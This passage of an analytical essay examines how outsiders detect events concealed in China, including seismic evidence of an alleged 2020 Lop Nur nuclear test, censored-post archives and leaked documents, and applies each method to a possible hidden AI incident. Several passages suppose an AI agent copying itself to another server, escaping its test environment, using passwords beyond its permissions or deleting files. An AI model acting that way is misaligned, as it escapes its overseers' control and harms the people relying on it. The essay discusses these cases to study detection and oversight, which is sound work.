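US officials probably know more than they have published. DiNanno said China had prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". Seismometers cannot measure the yield that designers planned, so Lewis and Stein inferred, before Yeaw released the seismic data, that the Americans had learned it from an informant or an intercepted message. Cohen and Atwood later reported in CNN's *US intelligence agencies tie Chinese explosive test...* that intelligence collected after June 2020 had been key evidence. Yeaw declined to say whether the government had any evidence besides the seismic readings.

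Such intelligence could make the seismic signal much more convincing if it came before analysts found the signal. Suppose an intercepted message gave the hour of a planned test, and analysts then found a tremor near Lop Nur at that hour. On the same crude assumptions as before, the chance of finding one by coincidence would be about 4%, even in the busy part of the day. If analysts instead searched years of recordings for anything odd near the site, they were bound to find something. Officials have not said whether the intelligence or the seismic signal came first.

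Decoupling is also attractive as an explanation because it could account for the gap between a planned yield of hundreds of tonnes and a signal of about ten. SWP multiplies the apparent yield by 20 to 40, gets 200 to 400 tonnes, and argues that a yield that large points to a nuclear explosion. But the multiplication assumes a cavity, so the argument is circular unless there is separate evidence of one. Without a cavity, the yield would be about 10 tonnes, which is small enough for conventional explosives.

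Christopher Ford, a former US official who once supervised DiNanno, finds the claims "highly credible". In *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026), he writes that the State Department's 2020 report on arms control already raised concerns about Lop Nur and referred cleared readers to a secret annex. Ford has seen evidence that outsiders have not, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he also helped prepare that report and has argued for years that the United States should hold small tests of its own. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim when the Polish institute PISM published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) on 17 February. PISM also notes that in 1997 the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test.

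Even if outsiders confirmed an explosion, they would not know whether China intended it. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might have run a safety test that accidentally produced a nuclear yield, as a US safety test did in 1957, with a yield of 500 tons. In that case, outsiders would have detected an undisclosed accident but mistaken it for deliberate cheating.

### What "low confidence" means

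Intelligence agencies distinguish probability from confidence. Probability is how likely they think something is, and US analysts use "likely" for anything from 55% to 80%. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. In US usage, low confidence generally means that the information is of uncertain credibility, too fragmentary to support solid conclusions, or from doubtful sources. Two analysts can therefore give the same probability with different levels of confidence, and the one with weaker evidence should be much readier to revise the estimate.

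The best-known example is the origin of COVID-19. In a declassified 2021 assessment, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection from an animal, all with low confidence. One agency, later identified as the FBI, favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. The Department of Energy moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA followed in January 2025, both with low confidence. According to the Associated Press, the CIA's change was not based on new intelligence.

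The CIA thought a laboratory leak more likely than the alternative but considered the evidence poor, so headlines that said it believed in a leak were much too strong. Agreement among three agencies is also much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations, because the agencies share many of their sources. The 2021 assessment judged that a conclusive answer would most likely require China's cooperation, even though the pandemic killed millions of people and some of the world's best-funded intelligence services had strong reasons to investigate it.

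US officials presented the 2020 nuclear test as fact, without publishing a confidence level. PISM inferred that their confidence was high because no members of Congress with access to the intelligence objected, but politicians have many reasons not to argue about secret evidence in public.

### Why governments publish or stay silent

Five years and seven months passed between the alleged test and DiNanno's speech. US agencies may have noticed something within hours, so detection did not necessarily take that long. Outsiders were mostly waiting for a government to decide to speak publicly.

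Governments usually stay silent about what they detect to protect their sources. If officials quote a conversation between two people, the other side knows whose phone was compromised. Ford writes that he and his colleagues were allowed to publish only the few sentences about China that appear in the 2020 report. A government may also stay silent to avoid a quarrel before a summit, or because it fears it has got something wrong.

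Governments can also have political reasons to publish intelligence. Cohen and Atwood's sources said the Trump administration wanted to draw China into nuclear arms talks, and that disclosing part of what it knew could add pressure. President Trump had also announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, which is easier to defend if China is already testing. These motives help to explain why the accusation came in 2026 and not in 2021, but they don't make it false. US officials confirmed the submarine sinking at Wuhan within a few months, when commercial photographs were already public and there was less to protect.

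Governments therefore disclose only some of what they know, and their choice depends on politics as well as the strength of the evidence. If the US government has never announced a hidden AI incident in China, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't know of one.

### Could intelligence agencies detect an AI incident?

Seismic sensors cannot detect an AI agent copying itself to another server. To learn of it, an intelligence agency would need to intercept communications, recruit someone who knew, or get into the company's network.

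Intercepted messages might reveal an emergency quickly, because engineers would call each other and managers would have to decide whom to tell. But much of this would happen on encrypted or internal systems, and an agency would have to be monitoring the right people already. China's reporting rules may help. A company must file a full account with the regulator after a serious incident, and a foreign agency with access to the regulator's systems could read it without entering the company's network. These filings would not reveal incidents that fell below the reporting thresholds or that the company illegally concealed.

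A human source could explain what the logs meant and who ordered the concealment, but recruiting one in China is dangerous. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. In May 2025 the CIA released Chinese-language recruitment videos aimed at officials, but these do not show whether it has a source inside an AI company. Ordinary researchers also run risks. Arab News' *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026) reports that Youlin Chen, an American who had published US-funded work on detecting such tests, had been held for nearly two years and faced trial on spying charges. An AI engineer who reads about his case will probably be more reluctant to tell a foreign colleague about an incident at work.

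Access to a company's network would give the most direct evidence, because it could include the logs themselves. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, showed that the agency had broken into the servers of the Chinese technology company Huawei, as the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in 2014. It is not publicly known whether the agency can do the same at DeepSeek or Alibaba today. An intruder would also have to find a few relevant entries among an enormous volume of routine records, and the company might delete them first.

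No US or allied agency appears to have said publicly how well it can follow events inside Chinese AI developers. Public statements about Chinese AI have addressed other subjects. The US intelligence community judged in its 2025 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting China's military and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain restricted chips. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. An agency could learn a great deal about chip purchases and queries to American models from records outside China and still miss an accident in a Chinese test environment.

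If an intelligence agency learned of a hidden AI incident, it would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Disclosure would prompt the company to look for the leak and close it, and the agency would lose a source of information on Chinese AI development that is probably worth more to it than one disclosure. The agency would have more reason to disclose the incident if an AI agent were attacking foreign systems. Governments could then warn potential victims and publish the technical signs of an attack without explaining how they had traced it to a Chinese developer.

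A public accusation about an incident that stayed inside the company would be harder to check than the one about Lop Nur. NORSAR could examine the Kazakh recording independently and say where it disagreed with Washington. Outside experts would have no equivalent recording of a runaway AI agent unless the government released the logs, and they would still have to trust that the logs were genuine.

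## Posts and notices saved before they are deleted

People who see an alarming post often copy it straight away, and Chinese censors cannot remove a copy once it is on a website abroad. Such copies can make an incident public, whereas an intelligence agency that learns of one can keep quiet for years. Foreign health officials first heard of the disease later named COVID-19 through such copies, less than a day after the city of Wuhan sent its hospitals a confidential notice.

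### Wuhan, 30 and 31 December 2019

In late December 2019, doctors at several Wuhan hospitals were treating patients for a pneumonia they could not identify. The city's health commission ordered hospitals to report such cases and barred the release of information to the public, according to PBS's *A Timeline of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19*. The times below are in Wuhan time, which is the same as Taiwan's and was 13 hours ahead of New York's. Most come from the US Congressional Research Service's chronology, *COVID-19 and China*.

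| Wuhan time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 December, 3:10 p.m. | The commission sends hospitals an "urgent notice" about pneumonia cases from the Huanan seafood market. Someone leaks it online within 12 minutes. |
| About 4 p.m. | Ai Fen, head of emergency medicine at Wuhan Central Hospital, reads a laboratory report that names SARS. She circles the word in red and sends a picture to colleagues and a former classmate. |
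| 5:43 p.m. | Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, tells his old classmates in a WeChat group about seven SARS cases and passes on the picture. |
| 6:50 p.m. | The commission sends a second notice, which leaks within 10 minutes. |
| 31 December, 2 a.m. | A user called "nomorepipe" posts screenshots on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board. |
| 3 a.m. | A doctor at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC) shares the post in a staff chat group, where the agency's deputy head, Lo Yi-chun, sees it. |
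| 8 a.m. | Taiwan's CDC contacts its counterpart in Beijing. |
| About 9:30 a.m. | A contact who follows the Chinese social network Weibo emails Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in Brooklyn. |
| 10:16 a.m. | The Shanghai news outlet Yicai reports that the notices are genuine, having called the commission's public hotline. |
| 12:59 p.m. | ProMED, a mailing list about disease outbreaks where Pollack is deputy editor, publishes an alert. |
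| 1:38 p.m. | The commission makes its first public statement and gives a figure of 27 cases. |

ProMED's alert went out a minute before midnight on 30 December in New York, so its date makes it look older than Taiwan's discovery, which came about ten hours earlier. Accounts of Lo's night differ slightly. In Central News Agency's *How an online post forewarned Taiwan about COVID-19* (2020), he was awake at 3 a.m., scrolling through his phone. In TIME's *Taiwan Says It Tried to Warn the World About Coronavirus*, an alert from his media monitoring team woke him at 6:30.

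Taiwan also emailed the World Health Organization (WHO) that day, and the two later disagreed about the email's timing and content. A WHO spokesperson told TIME that it arrived after Wuhan's announcement. The email mentions "at least seven" cases and cites what Wuhan's health officials had told the media, which suggests that Taiwan wrote it after Chinese outlets began reporting that morning but before seeing the commission's figure of 27. It did not mention spread between people. *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO* (2020), from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, argues that experts could infer such spread from the statement that patients were in isolation, but the health experts TIME consulted disagreed about that.

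The email made little difference to the WHO, which forwarded it to experts. Its headquarters had learned of the outbreak from ProMED, and its China office had found the commission's statement online, according to Medical Xpress' *Ten key moments in WHO's COVID-19 response* (2021). Beijing answered Taiwan that evening with the same public information, but Taiwan began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan that day.

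### The people who recognised the warning

The leaked notices spread widely on Chinese social media overnight, so many people could have raised the alarm abroad. Those who did had a good idea what the disease was. Pollack had worked during the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people and that Chinese authorities at first tried to hide. She told WIRED, in *How ProMED Crowdsourced the Arrival of Covid-19 and SARS*, that she thought, "until proven otherwise, this is SARS revisited". ProMED does not publish a rumour without a second source, so she and her colleagues searched until they found Yicai's report.

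Lo judged the PTT post by its details, which included a chest scan, a test result and what looked like messages between doctors. The test result had no date or official stamp, which made him think a doctor had passed it on as soon as it arrived, he told the Taipei Times. The word "SARS" alarmed him most, although it was a laboratory error and the patient had a new coronavirus related to the one that causes SARS. The mistake probably helped, since an unfamiliar, unnamed virus might have worried fewer people.

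Late on 30 December, American time, a member of the disease-tracking forum FluTrackers posted a Hong Kong newspaper report of 27 cases. Sharon Sanders, who runs the forum, recalled in an account published by the Alabama Digital Humanities Center that China's announcements of human bird flu cases had usually covered one to four people at a time. She had followed diseases in China since 2006 and could not remember a first report that large. She also assumed that nothing gets past Chinese censors without official approval, so she took the Chinese media coverage to mean that the outbreak was serious.

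HealthMap, an automated system run by Boston Children's Hospital, sent a short alert about the outbreak about half an hour before ProMED's and rated its seriousness three out of five, according to the Oliver Wyman Forum. ProMED's editors gave readers more reason to worry. A moderator's note in ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) compared the online chatter to the rumours that had accompanied the first SARS outbreak.

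All of these alerts drew on a small set of material from the same city, so they were not independent evidence of an outbreak. The best confirmation that morning was Yicai's phone call, because the hotline staff worked for the body that had issued the notices.

The first outsiders learned of the outbreak about half a day after the first notice, but three to six weeks after the first illness. Chinese authorities date the earliest known patient's symptoms to 8 December, while other accounts put them on 1 December or 17 November. Nobody was hiding an outbreak for most of those weeks, because doctors had not yet realised there was one.

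The saved posts also left out the most important fact, that the disease spread between people. Chinese authorities did not confirm this until 20 January, and for several days before that the official count in Wuhan had stayed at 41 cases. Identifying the virus took laboratory work, and a Shanghai team published its genome on 11 January.

### Copying everything and checking back

In the Wuhan case, someone happened to take screenshots before the originals disappeared. Researchers have tried to depend less on luck by copying posts in bulk and checking later which are gone.

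In January 2011, Weiboscope, a project at the University of Hong Kong, began saving Weibo posts before they were deleted. It tracked about 350,000 users with more than 1,000 followers each, according to *Weiboscope & WeChatscope* (Fu, 2016). A program regularly downloaded their new posts through a data interface provided by Sina, Weibo's owner. It later checked the posts again and marked any that had vanished. ChinaFile's *Weiboscope* reports that the project collected 226 million posts in 2012, of which more than 10.9 million, about 5%, later became inaccessible. The 10.9 million include posts that users deleted themselves.

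GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, runs similar archives called FreeWeibo and FreeWeChat. FreeWeChat saves public WeChat posts that contain sensitive keywords and checks them again later. If a post is gone, the error message shows whether WeChat censored it or its author removed it. GreatFire reports that the archive holds more than 45 million posts, of which WeChat has since censored over 700,000. China Digital Times, a news site based in California, relies more on editors, who republish deleted articles and leaked censorship instructions.

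As with satellites, the chance of catching something short-lived depends on the time between visits. Software that checks an author's page once a day has a 25% chance of saving a post that stays up for six hours. Checking thousands of accounts more often requires many requests, which platforms can detect and block.

People who archive censored material inside China also take personal risks. In 2020 a Chinese magazine published Ai Fen's account of how her hospital had reprimanded her, and it disappeared from the magazine's website the same day. Volunteers saved it, along with many other censored reports, on sites such as Terminus2049. By May, some of those volunteers were missing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

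### What the censors removed

The best-known study of deleted posts is *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, by King, Pan and Roberts (2013). They wrote software that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before censors had read them, and then revisited each post to see whether it was still there. The posts covered 85 topics, from the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. Including later rounds, the dataset contained about 11.4 million posts. Censors had removed roughly 13% on average, and the vast majority of the deletions that were timed happened within 24 hours of posting.

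They then looked for sudden bursts of posts on a topic, found 87, and worked out which event had caused each one. For every burst they calculated

censorship magnitude = share deleted during the burst − share deleted at other times

The average was 27 percentage points for events that could bring crowds together, such as protests, compared with −1 for government policies and −4 for other news. Posts that attacked the government were no more likely to be deleted than posts that supported it. King and colleagues concluded that the censors mainly wanted to stop people from organising.

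One heavily censored topic resembles the incidents that outsiders would want to find. Posts from Jiangsu said that battery factories had given children lead poisoning and that hospitals refused to give patients their test results. Villagers had gathered at a factory to demand answers, which was probably why censors stepped in. Someone who archived those posts would have had a good clue to a hidden industrial accident.

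*Censored Contagion* (2020), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, examined blocked words, a form of censorship that King and colleagues could not measure. The live-streaming app YY stores its list of forbidden words on the user's device and updates it whenever the app starts. Citizen Lab had worked out how to decode the list and had checked it hourly since 2015, downloading every update. On 31 December 2019, YY added 45 terms about the outbreak, including "unknown Wuhan pneumonia" and "Wuhan seafood market".

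WeChat keeps its list on its own servers, so the researchers had to test it from outside. They set up a group chat with three accounts, one registered to a Chinese phone number and two to Canadian ones. A Canadian account sent the text of news articles to the group. If the Chinese account didn't receive a message, the researchers shortened the text until they found the words that triggered the block. Between 1 January and 15 February 2020, they found 516 blocked word combinations related to the virus. By May, the count had reached 2,174, according to Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion II* (2020).

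YY's list could have served as an alarm, because its 31 December update showed the city, the market and the type of disease on the same day as Wuhan's first public statement. But Citizen Lab did not publish its findings until March 2020, when they were useful mainly as evidence of early censorship. Hourly data collection shortens the detection lag only if someone reads the data promptly.

### Fewer open doors since then

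Collecting posts in bulk has become harder as Chinese platforms have restricted outside access. Weiboscope depended on Sina's data interface, and its collection of posts from more than 100,000 accounts, described by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), ended in 2018. FreeWeChat is still running but had to change hosts. After complaints made on behalf of WeChat's owner, Tencent, the American hosting company Vultr suspended the archive's servers in June 2025 and gave notice in November that it would close the account, so GreatFire moved the archive elsewhere. In one complaint, Tencent's representatives objected that the site displayed articles "censored/blocked by WeChat official channels", openly acknowledging the censorship.

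No single method has replaced bulk collection. Some researchers use commercial databases. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, used one called Wisers to count posts about a woman whose alleged abuse had caused an outcry, and found 345 on the busiest day. Such counts track attention over time, but a drop can mean either censorship or lost interest. Others rely on people in China to send material out. The best-known recipient is Teacher Li, a Chinese artist in Italy who posts his followers' submissions on X. His posts for the 2026 anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown had more than 10 million views, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). This approach needs no access to a platform's data, but somebody in China has to decide that a post matters and risk sending it. It works better for street protests than for a technical fault that few people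 would recognise.

AI has probably made posts easier to collect and to censor. King and colleagues believed that censors in 2011 read most posts by hand, and many posts stayed up for hours as a result. A language model can now sort posts by meaning, so an archivist no longer needs to guess every keyword. A platform can use the same kind of model to block a post before anyone sees it.

### When a deleted post is evidence

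Censors delete false rumours as well as true reports, so a deletion does not prove that a post was true. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang for spreading rumours, and he turned out to be largely right. But after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, a false claim that iodine in salt protects against radiation spread through Zhejiang province, and people rushed to buy salt. King and colleagues found that censors deleted posts about the claim at a high rate, although it had nothing to do with the government.

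An observer needs to compare how often censors delete posts about a real AI accident with how often they delete false rumours of one. Suppose they would delete 90% of the true posts and 80% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio for one deletion would then be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so the deletion is almost no evidence that an accident happened. Replacing the 80% with the 13% of posts that disappeared on average in the 2011 study would give a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.13, or about 7, and overstate the evidence.

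Twenty deleted posts on the same topic would not be much stronger evidence of an incident than one, because censors appear to choose topics and then remove everything on them.

A change in the overall deletion rate might be more informative. King and colleagues examined deletions in the five days before three political events that the news media had not predicted. Before the arrest of Ai Weiwei in April 2011, censors were deleting posts about him at more than twice the expected rate of about 10%. Before a surprise agreement between China and Vietnam over the South China Sea, deletions fell sharply. The changes were larger than in any other five-day period in the data. But the researchers knew the outcomes when they chose the events, and they counted both a rise and a fall as a signal. They called for a test on events that had not yet happened.

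The contents of a blocklist are better evidence. Censors delete posts about "pneumonia" for many reasons, but a platform has little reason to add "unknown Wuhan pneumonia" and "Wuhan seafood market" on the same day unless people are talking about something specific. Even then, the list only shows what people are saying, which could be wrong. YY also blocked "P4 virus lab" that day, which is evidence that users were discussing a laboratory but very weak evidence that the virus came from one.

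An archive with no deleted posts about an AI accident is only weak evidence that no accident happened. YY checks messages on the sender's device and WeChat checks them on a server, so a blocked message never reaches anyone who could copy it. Some people also decide not to post.

### Who would post about an AI failure?

The people who know the most about an AI incident would be the least likely to post about it. The table gives plausible search terms for three groups.

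| Who might post | What they could have seen | Chinese terms to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers | A model leaving its test environment or using passwords it should not have | 沙箱逃逸 (sandbox escape), 越权 (exceeding permissions), 失控 (out of control) |
| Business customers | An agent deleting files or sending data to the wrong place | 智能体 (AI agent) together with 误删 (deleted by mistake) or 删库 (wiped the database) |
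| Ordinary users | A service going down or giving bizarre answers | A product name together with 崩了 (it's down) or 胡言乱语 (talking nonsense) |

Searches for most of these terms would return many irrelevant posts. People write 失控 ("out of control") about cars, tempers and house prices, and the name of ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, also means a bun filled with bean paste. The searches could also miss relevant posts, because Chinese internet users often avoid censors by replacing a forbidden word with one that sounds or looks similar, and engineers have their own slang and project names. In the Wuhan case, one familiar word was enough to alarm a doctor in Taiwan. No term has the same effect for AI, and an engineer might describe a serious escape as a "permissions issue".

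Outage complaints would be easier to measure. A collector could reliably detect outages by counting complaints that a particular chatbot is down and looking for days when the count is far above normal, much as King and colleagues looked for bursts. But few outages would involve a model out of control, and an incident that engineers contained without stopping the service would produce no complaints.

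Censors might also leave many posts about an AI failure alone. If the 2011 findings still hold, censors don't prioritize complaints about a faulty product unless the complaints lead people to act together. But some companies that build AI models also run the platforms where people would complain. Tencent owns WeChat, and ByteDance owns the video app Douyin. Either could remove posts about its own AI products without waiting for an order, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company was protecting the state or its own reputation.

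The studies above do not document any deleted Chinese posts about an AI product failure, which is unsurprising because King and colleagues' 85 topics did not include AI and Citizen Lab was looking for content about the coronavirus. FreeWeChat's 45 million posts could well contain some, and searching the censored ones for AI product names would be an easy first step.

A saved post about an AI incident would also be harder to believe than the one Lo read. The chest scan and the test result convinced him partly because few people could have invented them. Today anyone can use an image generator to make a convincing screenshot of an internal chat or a server log. Yicai confirmed the Wuhan notices by calling a public hotline, but a reporter with a screenshot from an AI company would have to call its press office. A denial would settle little, so to take the story further the reporter would need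 the original file or someone inside the company willing to vouch for the screenshot.

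## Leaked documents

Internal documents can show what the people in charge knew about an incident, which satellite images and saved posts rarely do, even when they show that something happened. A dated report with an official's name on it is good evidence that the official had certain figures on a certain day, and outsiders need such evidence to tell a cover-up from ignorance.

### Two counts of the same epidemic

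On 10 February 2020, China reported 2,478 new confirmed cases of COVID-19 nationwide. An internal report for the same day listed 5,918 new cases in Hubei alone, the province that contains Wuhan. Someone who claimed to work in the Chinese healthcare system gave the report to CNN, along with other files from Hubei's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, 117 pages in all. CNN's *The Wuhan files* (2020) made the larger figure public on 1 December, almost ten months later.

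The gap is less damning than it looks, because the internal total combines three categories.

| Category | What doctors needed | New cases in Hubei, 10 February |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A positive laboratory test | 2,345 |
| Clinically diagnosed | Symptoms backed by an X-ray or CT scan | 1,772 |
| Suspected | Fever, signs of pneumonia and contact with a known case | 1,796 |

(The three figures add up to 5,913, five short of the reported total.) The public figure covered only confirmed cases, and Hubei's 2,345 fits within the national 2,478, so officials do not seem to have falsified that day's count. They used a narrow definition that left out 1,772 patients whom doctors had examined and judged to be infected. By mid-February the authorities were counting such patients as confirmed.

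The gap in reported deaths is harder to explain. The files list 196 confirmed deaths in Hubei on 17 February, but the province announced 93. Both figures are supposed to be confirmed deaths, so a difference in definition can't explain the gap, although slow paperwork might. Twice, the public figure was slightly higher than the internal one, which looks more like confusion than deception. CNN found no proof of deliberate concealment and no sign that Beijing was directing local decisions. Andrew Mertha, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University who reviewed the files, thought the February gap did look like deception.

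The files also contain facts that no outside observer could have measured. An audit on 10 January found that the test kits regularly missed infections. A report from early March put the average time from first symptoms to a confirmed diagnosis at 23.3 days, so officials' own picture of the epidemic had been about three weeks out of date. Officials probably did not know some of what they appeared, from abroad, to be concealing.

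CNN asked six experts to check the documents. One had already seen some of the reports during confidential research, which is stronger confirmation than an opinion that they look right. The files' metadata listed serving officials as authors, and a forensic specialist found no sign of tampering.

### The minutes of December 2022

The next document leaked within days. On 23 December 2022, shortly after China abandoned its strict "zero-COVID" controls, news organisations reported on the minutes of an internal National Health Commission meeting. The minutes estimated that 248 million people, 17.65% of the population, had caught the virus between 1 and 20 December. *Nearly 250 million people in China could have COVID-19, leaked document shows* (Kai, Wan and Lee, 2022) dates the meeting to 20 December, though other reports put it a day later. It cites a senior state media journalist who said that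 someone at the meeting had leaked the minutes in the public interest.

Journalists disagreed about how far to trust the document. Bloomberg had confirmed the figures with people involved in the discussions, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *China outbreak looks to be world's biggest*, and the Financial Times also cited people familiar with the meeting. Bloomberg and the Financial Times may have spoken to the same people, in which case they count as one source. Ritchie, Gan and colleagues wrote in *Leaked notes from Chinese health officials estimate 250 million Covid-19 infections* that CNN could not confirm the estimate. The South China Morning Post still called the document unverified about a week later.

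Simple arithmetic can test whether the minutes' figures are consistent with each other. The minutes also give a figure of nearly 37 million infections for a single day that week. If that day was 20 December, the two figures fit an epidemic that doubled about every four and a half days, which is plausible for a fast-spreading variant in a population with little immunity. This check mainly rules out a careless forgery, because a competent forger could also have made the numbers fit.

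If the minutes are genuine, the commission had an estimate of 248 million infections while its public count remained tiny. On 25 December it stopped publishing daily case numbers without giving a reason, Bloomberg News reported. China's disease control centre then announced 14 deaths for the period from 1 to 29 December. Even genuine minutes would not show that the estimate of 248 million was correct, and researchers needed other kinds of evidence to work out how many people died. Officials released fuller data on hospital patients and deaths on 14 January, according to WHO (2023), about three weeks after the leak.

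### Authenticating the Xinjiang Police Files

In 2017 the Chinese government began interning Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, perhaps more than a million of them, in what it calls vocational training centres. Satellite images had already shown the centres' walls and watchtowers when the researcher Adrian Zenz and 14 news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files on 24 May 2022, which revealed officials' internal orders. In a 2017 speech Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party's secretary for Xinjiang, told police to shoot dead any detainee who ran even a few steps. Spreadsheets from Konasheher county indicate that the authorities had locked up more than 12% of its non-Han adults.

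An anonymous hacker had taken the files from police computers in Konasheher and Tekes counties and sent them to Zenz. Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, and Beijing has sanctioned him. The files needed careful checking because their source was unknown and their recipient had strong views. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) describes how he checked them, and the news organisations ran their own tests.

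The metadata gave one line of evidence that the photographs are genuine. Photographs from the detention centre in Tekes carry the serial number of a single Canon camera and dates from September 2017 to September 2018. The portraits from Konasheher have no camera data, but each filename contains an identity number and a time. When Zenz sorted the portraits by time and place and played them in quick succession, the same doors, posters and marks on the wall appeared throughout each session. Anyone can edit a timestamp with free software, but it would take far more work to make thousands of them agree with the backgrounds of the pictures.

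Chinese identity numbers also encode the holder's date of birth and sex. Zenz's team used these details to sort the portraits into groups and found a few obvious errors, such as a young child with an older adult's number. He considered such errors normal for government records from Xinjiang, and finding none might have been more suspicious.

The next question was whether the people were real. Of the 5,074 portraits, 4,989 matched someone in the spreadsheets, but that shows only that the files are consistent with each other. Just 209 of the identity numbers also appeared in outside sources, and 195 of those came from an earlier leak that Zenz himself had obtained. He argues that a forger would probably have reused more numbers that were already public. That is reasonable, but the small overlap also means that outsiders could check very few of the numbers.

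Relatives abroad provided better evidence. Abdurahman Hasan, a businessman who had fled Xinjiang, recognised his wife, Tunsagul Nurmemet, in one of the portraits. He had heard in 2017 that she was in a camp. He learned from the files that she had received a 16-year sentence, according to *Datenleak gibt einzigartigen Einblick in Chinas brutalen Unterdrückungsapparat* (Epp, Giesen and colleagues, 2022). BBC reporters also called the numbers listed for more than 150 police officers and officials, and several answered and confirmed their names and jobs, according to VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just 'Lies and Rumors'*.

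Such checks cover only a small share of the entries. If journalists picked 30 entries at random and all proved correct, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one entry in ten was false, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. But the checked entries are not a random sample, because the checks depend on relatives who live abroad and talk to reporters. Nurmemet was already listed in a public database of victims, so a forger could have found her name there, but inventing a photograph that her husband would recognise would have been much harder.

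Zenz also compared the files with known documents. The files include a complete copy of a classified document that outsiders had previously seen only in edited form. In one speech, Chen describes remarks by Zhao Kezhi, the minister of public security, and the files also contain a transcript of Zhao's speech. Official reports confirm that Zhao was in Xinjiang at the time. A staff list for one camp assigns police to four floors in each of four buildings, and satellite images show four large four-storey buildings. Journalists at Der Spiegel located the Tekes detention centre by matching a photograph of its yard, including two grey doors, with a satellite image.

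Finally, people outside the project reviewed the material. Zenz's paper went through peer review at an academic journal, and the news organisations gave samples to forensic experts. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported that Michael Clarke, an Australian scholar of Xinjiang, examined the paper and the underlying documents. USA Today acknowledged that the news organisations still could not verify every record.

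China's foreign ministry dismissed the files as "lies and rumors", and its embassy in Washington did not answer specific questions about them. This response is almost no evidence either way, because Chinese diplomats would presumably deny a true leak about as readily as a false one. They had also called an earlier set of leaked camp documents "pure fabrication".

Together, the checks leave little doubt that most of the archive is genuine. They are weaker evidence that any single document is genuine, because someone could slip one forged speech into thousands of real files. Zenz conceded in ChinaFile that he could not fully corroborate the minister's speech from open sources, although a summary on a local government website repeats some of its key phrases.

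### i-Soon and Geedge

Two later leaks came from technology companies and contained material closer to what an AI developer would have on its servers. In mid-February 2024, someone posted files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacks for Chinese police and other agencies, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A Taiwanese analyst found and publicized them, according to TechRadar's *Massive leak reveals extent of China's foreign hacking activities*. The files included contracts, client lists and staff chats. They showed that i-Soon charged $55,000 to hack Vietnam's economy ministry, and one researcher counted 14 governments among its targets.

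Within days, two company employees told Bajak and Kang (2024) that the leak was real and that the police were investigating (*Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike*). Security firms also compared the files with attacks they had already tracked. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connects the company to three known hacking groups. The comparison was unusually good evidence because the firms had collected their own data years before anyone saw the leak.

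Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) quotes an analyst who suspected a disgruntled employee, and staff morale was poor. Someone had registered the email account behind the GitHub page a month earlier, which suggests planning, but a rival contractor or a foreign intelligence service could also have planned the leak.

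The files from Geedge Networks, which builds internet censorship systems, took longer to reach the public. More than 100,000 internal documents leaked in 2024. Journalists, Amnesty International, the Tor Project and other groups then studied them for almost a year, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). More than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages became public on 11 September 2025. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* traces them to Geedge and a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Globe and Mail lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among the company's customers.

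Experts can learn more from source code than from a memo, because they can read how a program is supposed to block traffic and then test whether a real network behaves that way. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed study of the Geedge code.

### What leaks leave out

Outsiders can order a satellite image or program a computer to collect posts, but they get an internal file only when someone decides to send it or manages to steal it. The delays in these five cases varied widely.

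| Leak | What the delay covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hubei files | From the 10 February case count to publication | Almost 10 months |
| Health commission minutes | From the meeting to the first reports | 2–3 days |
| Xinjiang Police Files | From most of the records (2017–18) to publication | About 3½–5 years |
| i-Soon | From the targeting of Taiwan's health ministry in early 2021 to the leak | About 3 years |
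| Geedge | From the leak in 2024 to publication | Almost a year, mostly for checking |

The minutes came out quickly because they were short and made urgent by a current crisis. The Xinjiang and Geedge leaks were large archives, which are easier to authenticate but take months to read.

A leak may also be selective. The Hubei files give detailed figures for only two days, and CNN did not know why its source had picked those papers. The Associated Press reviewed the i-Soon files and found no successful hack of a NATO country. The security analyst Dakota Cary pointed out that leaking evidence of such a hack would have made the Chinese authorities more determined to find the leaker. If the leaker withheld files for that reason, observers cannot infer from their absence whether i-Soon hacked NATO members.

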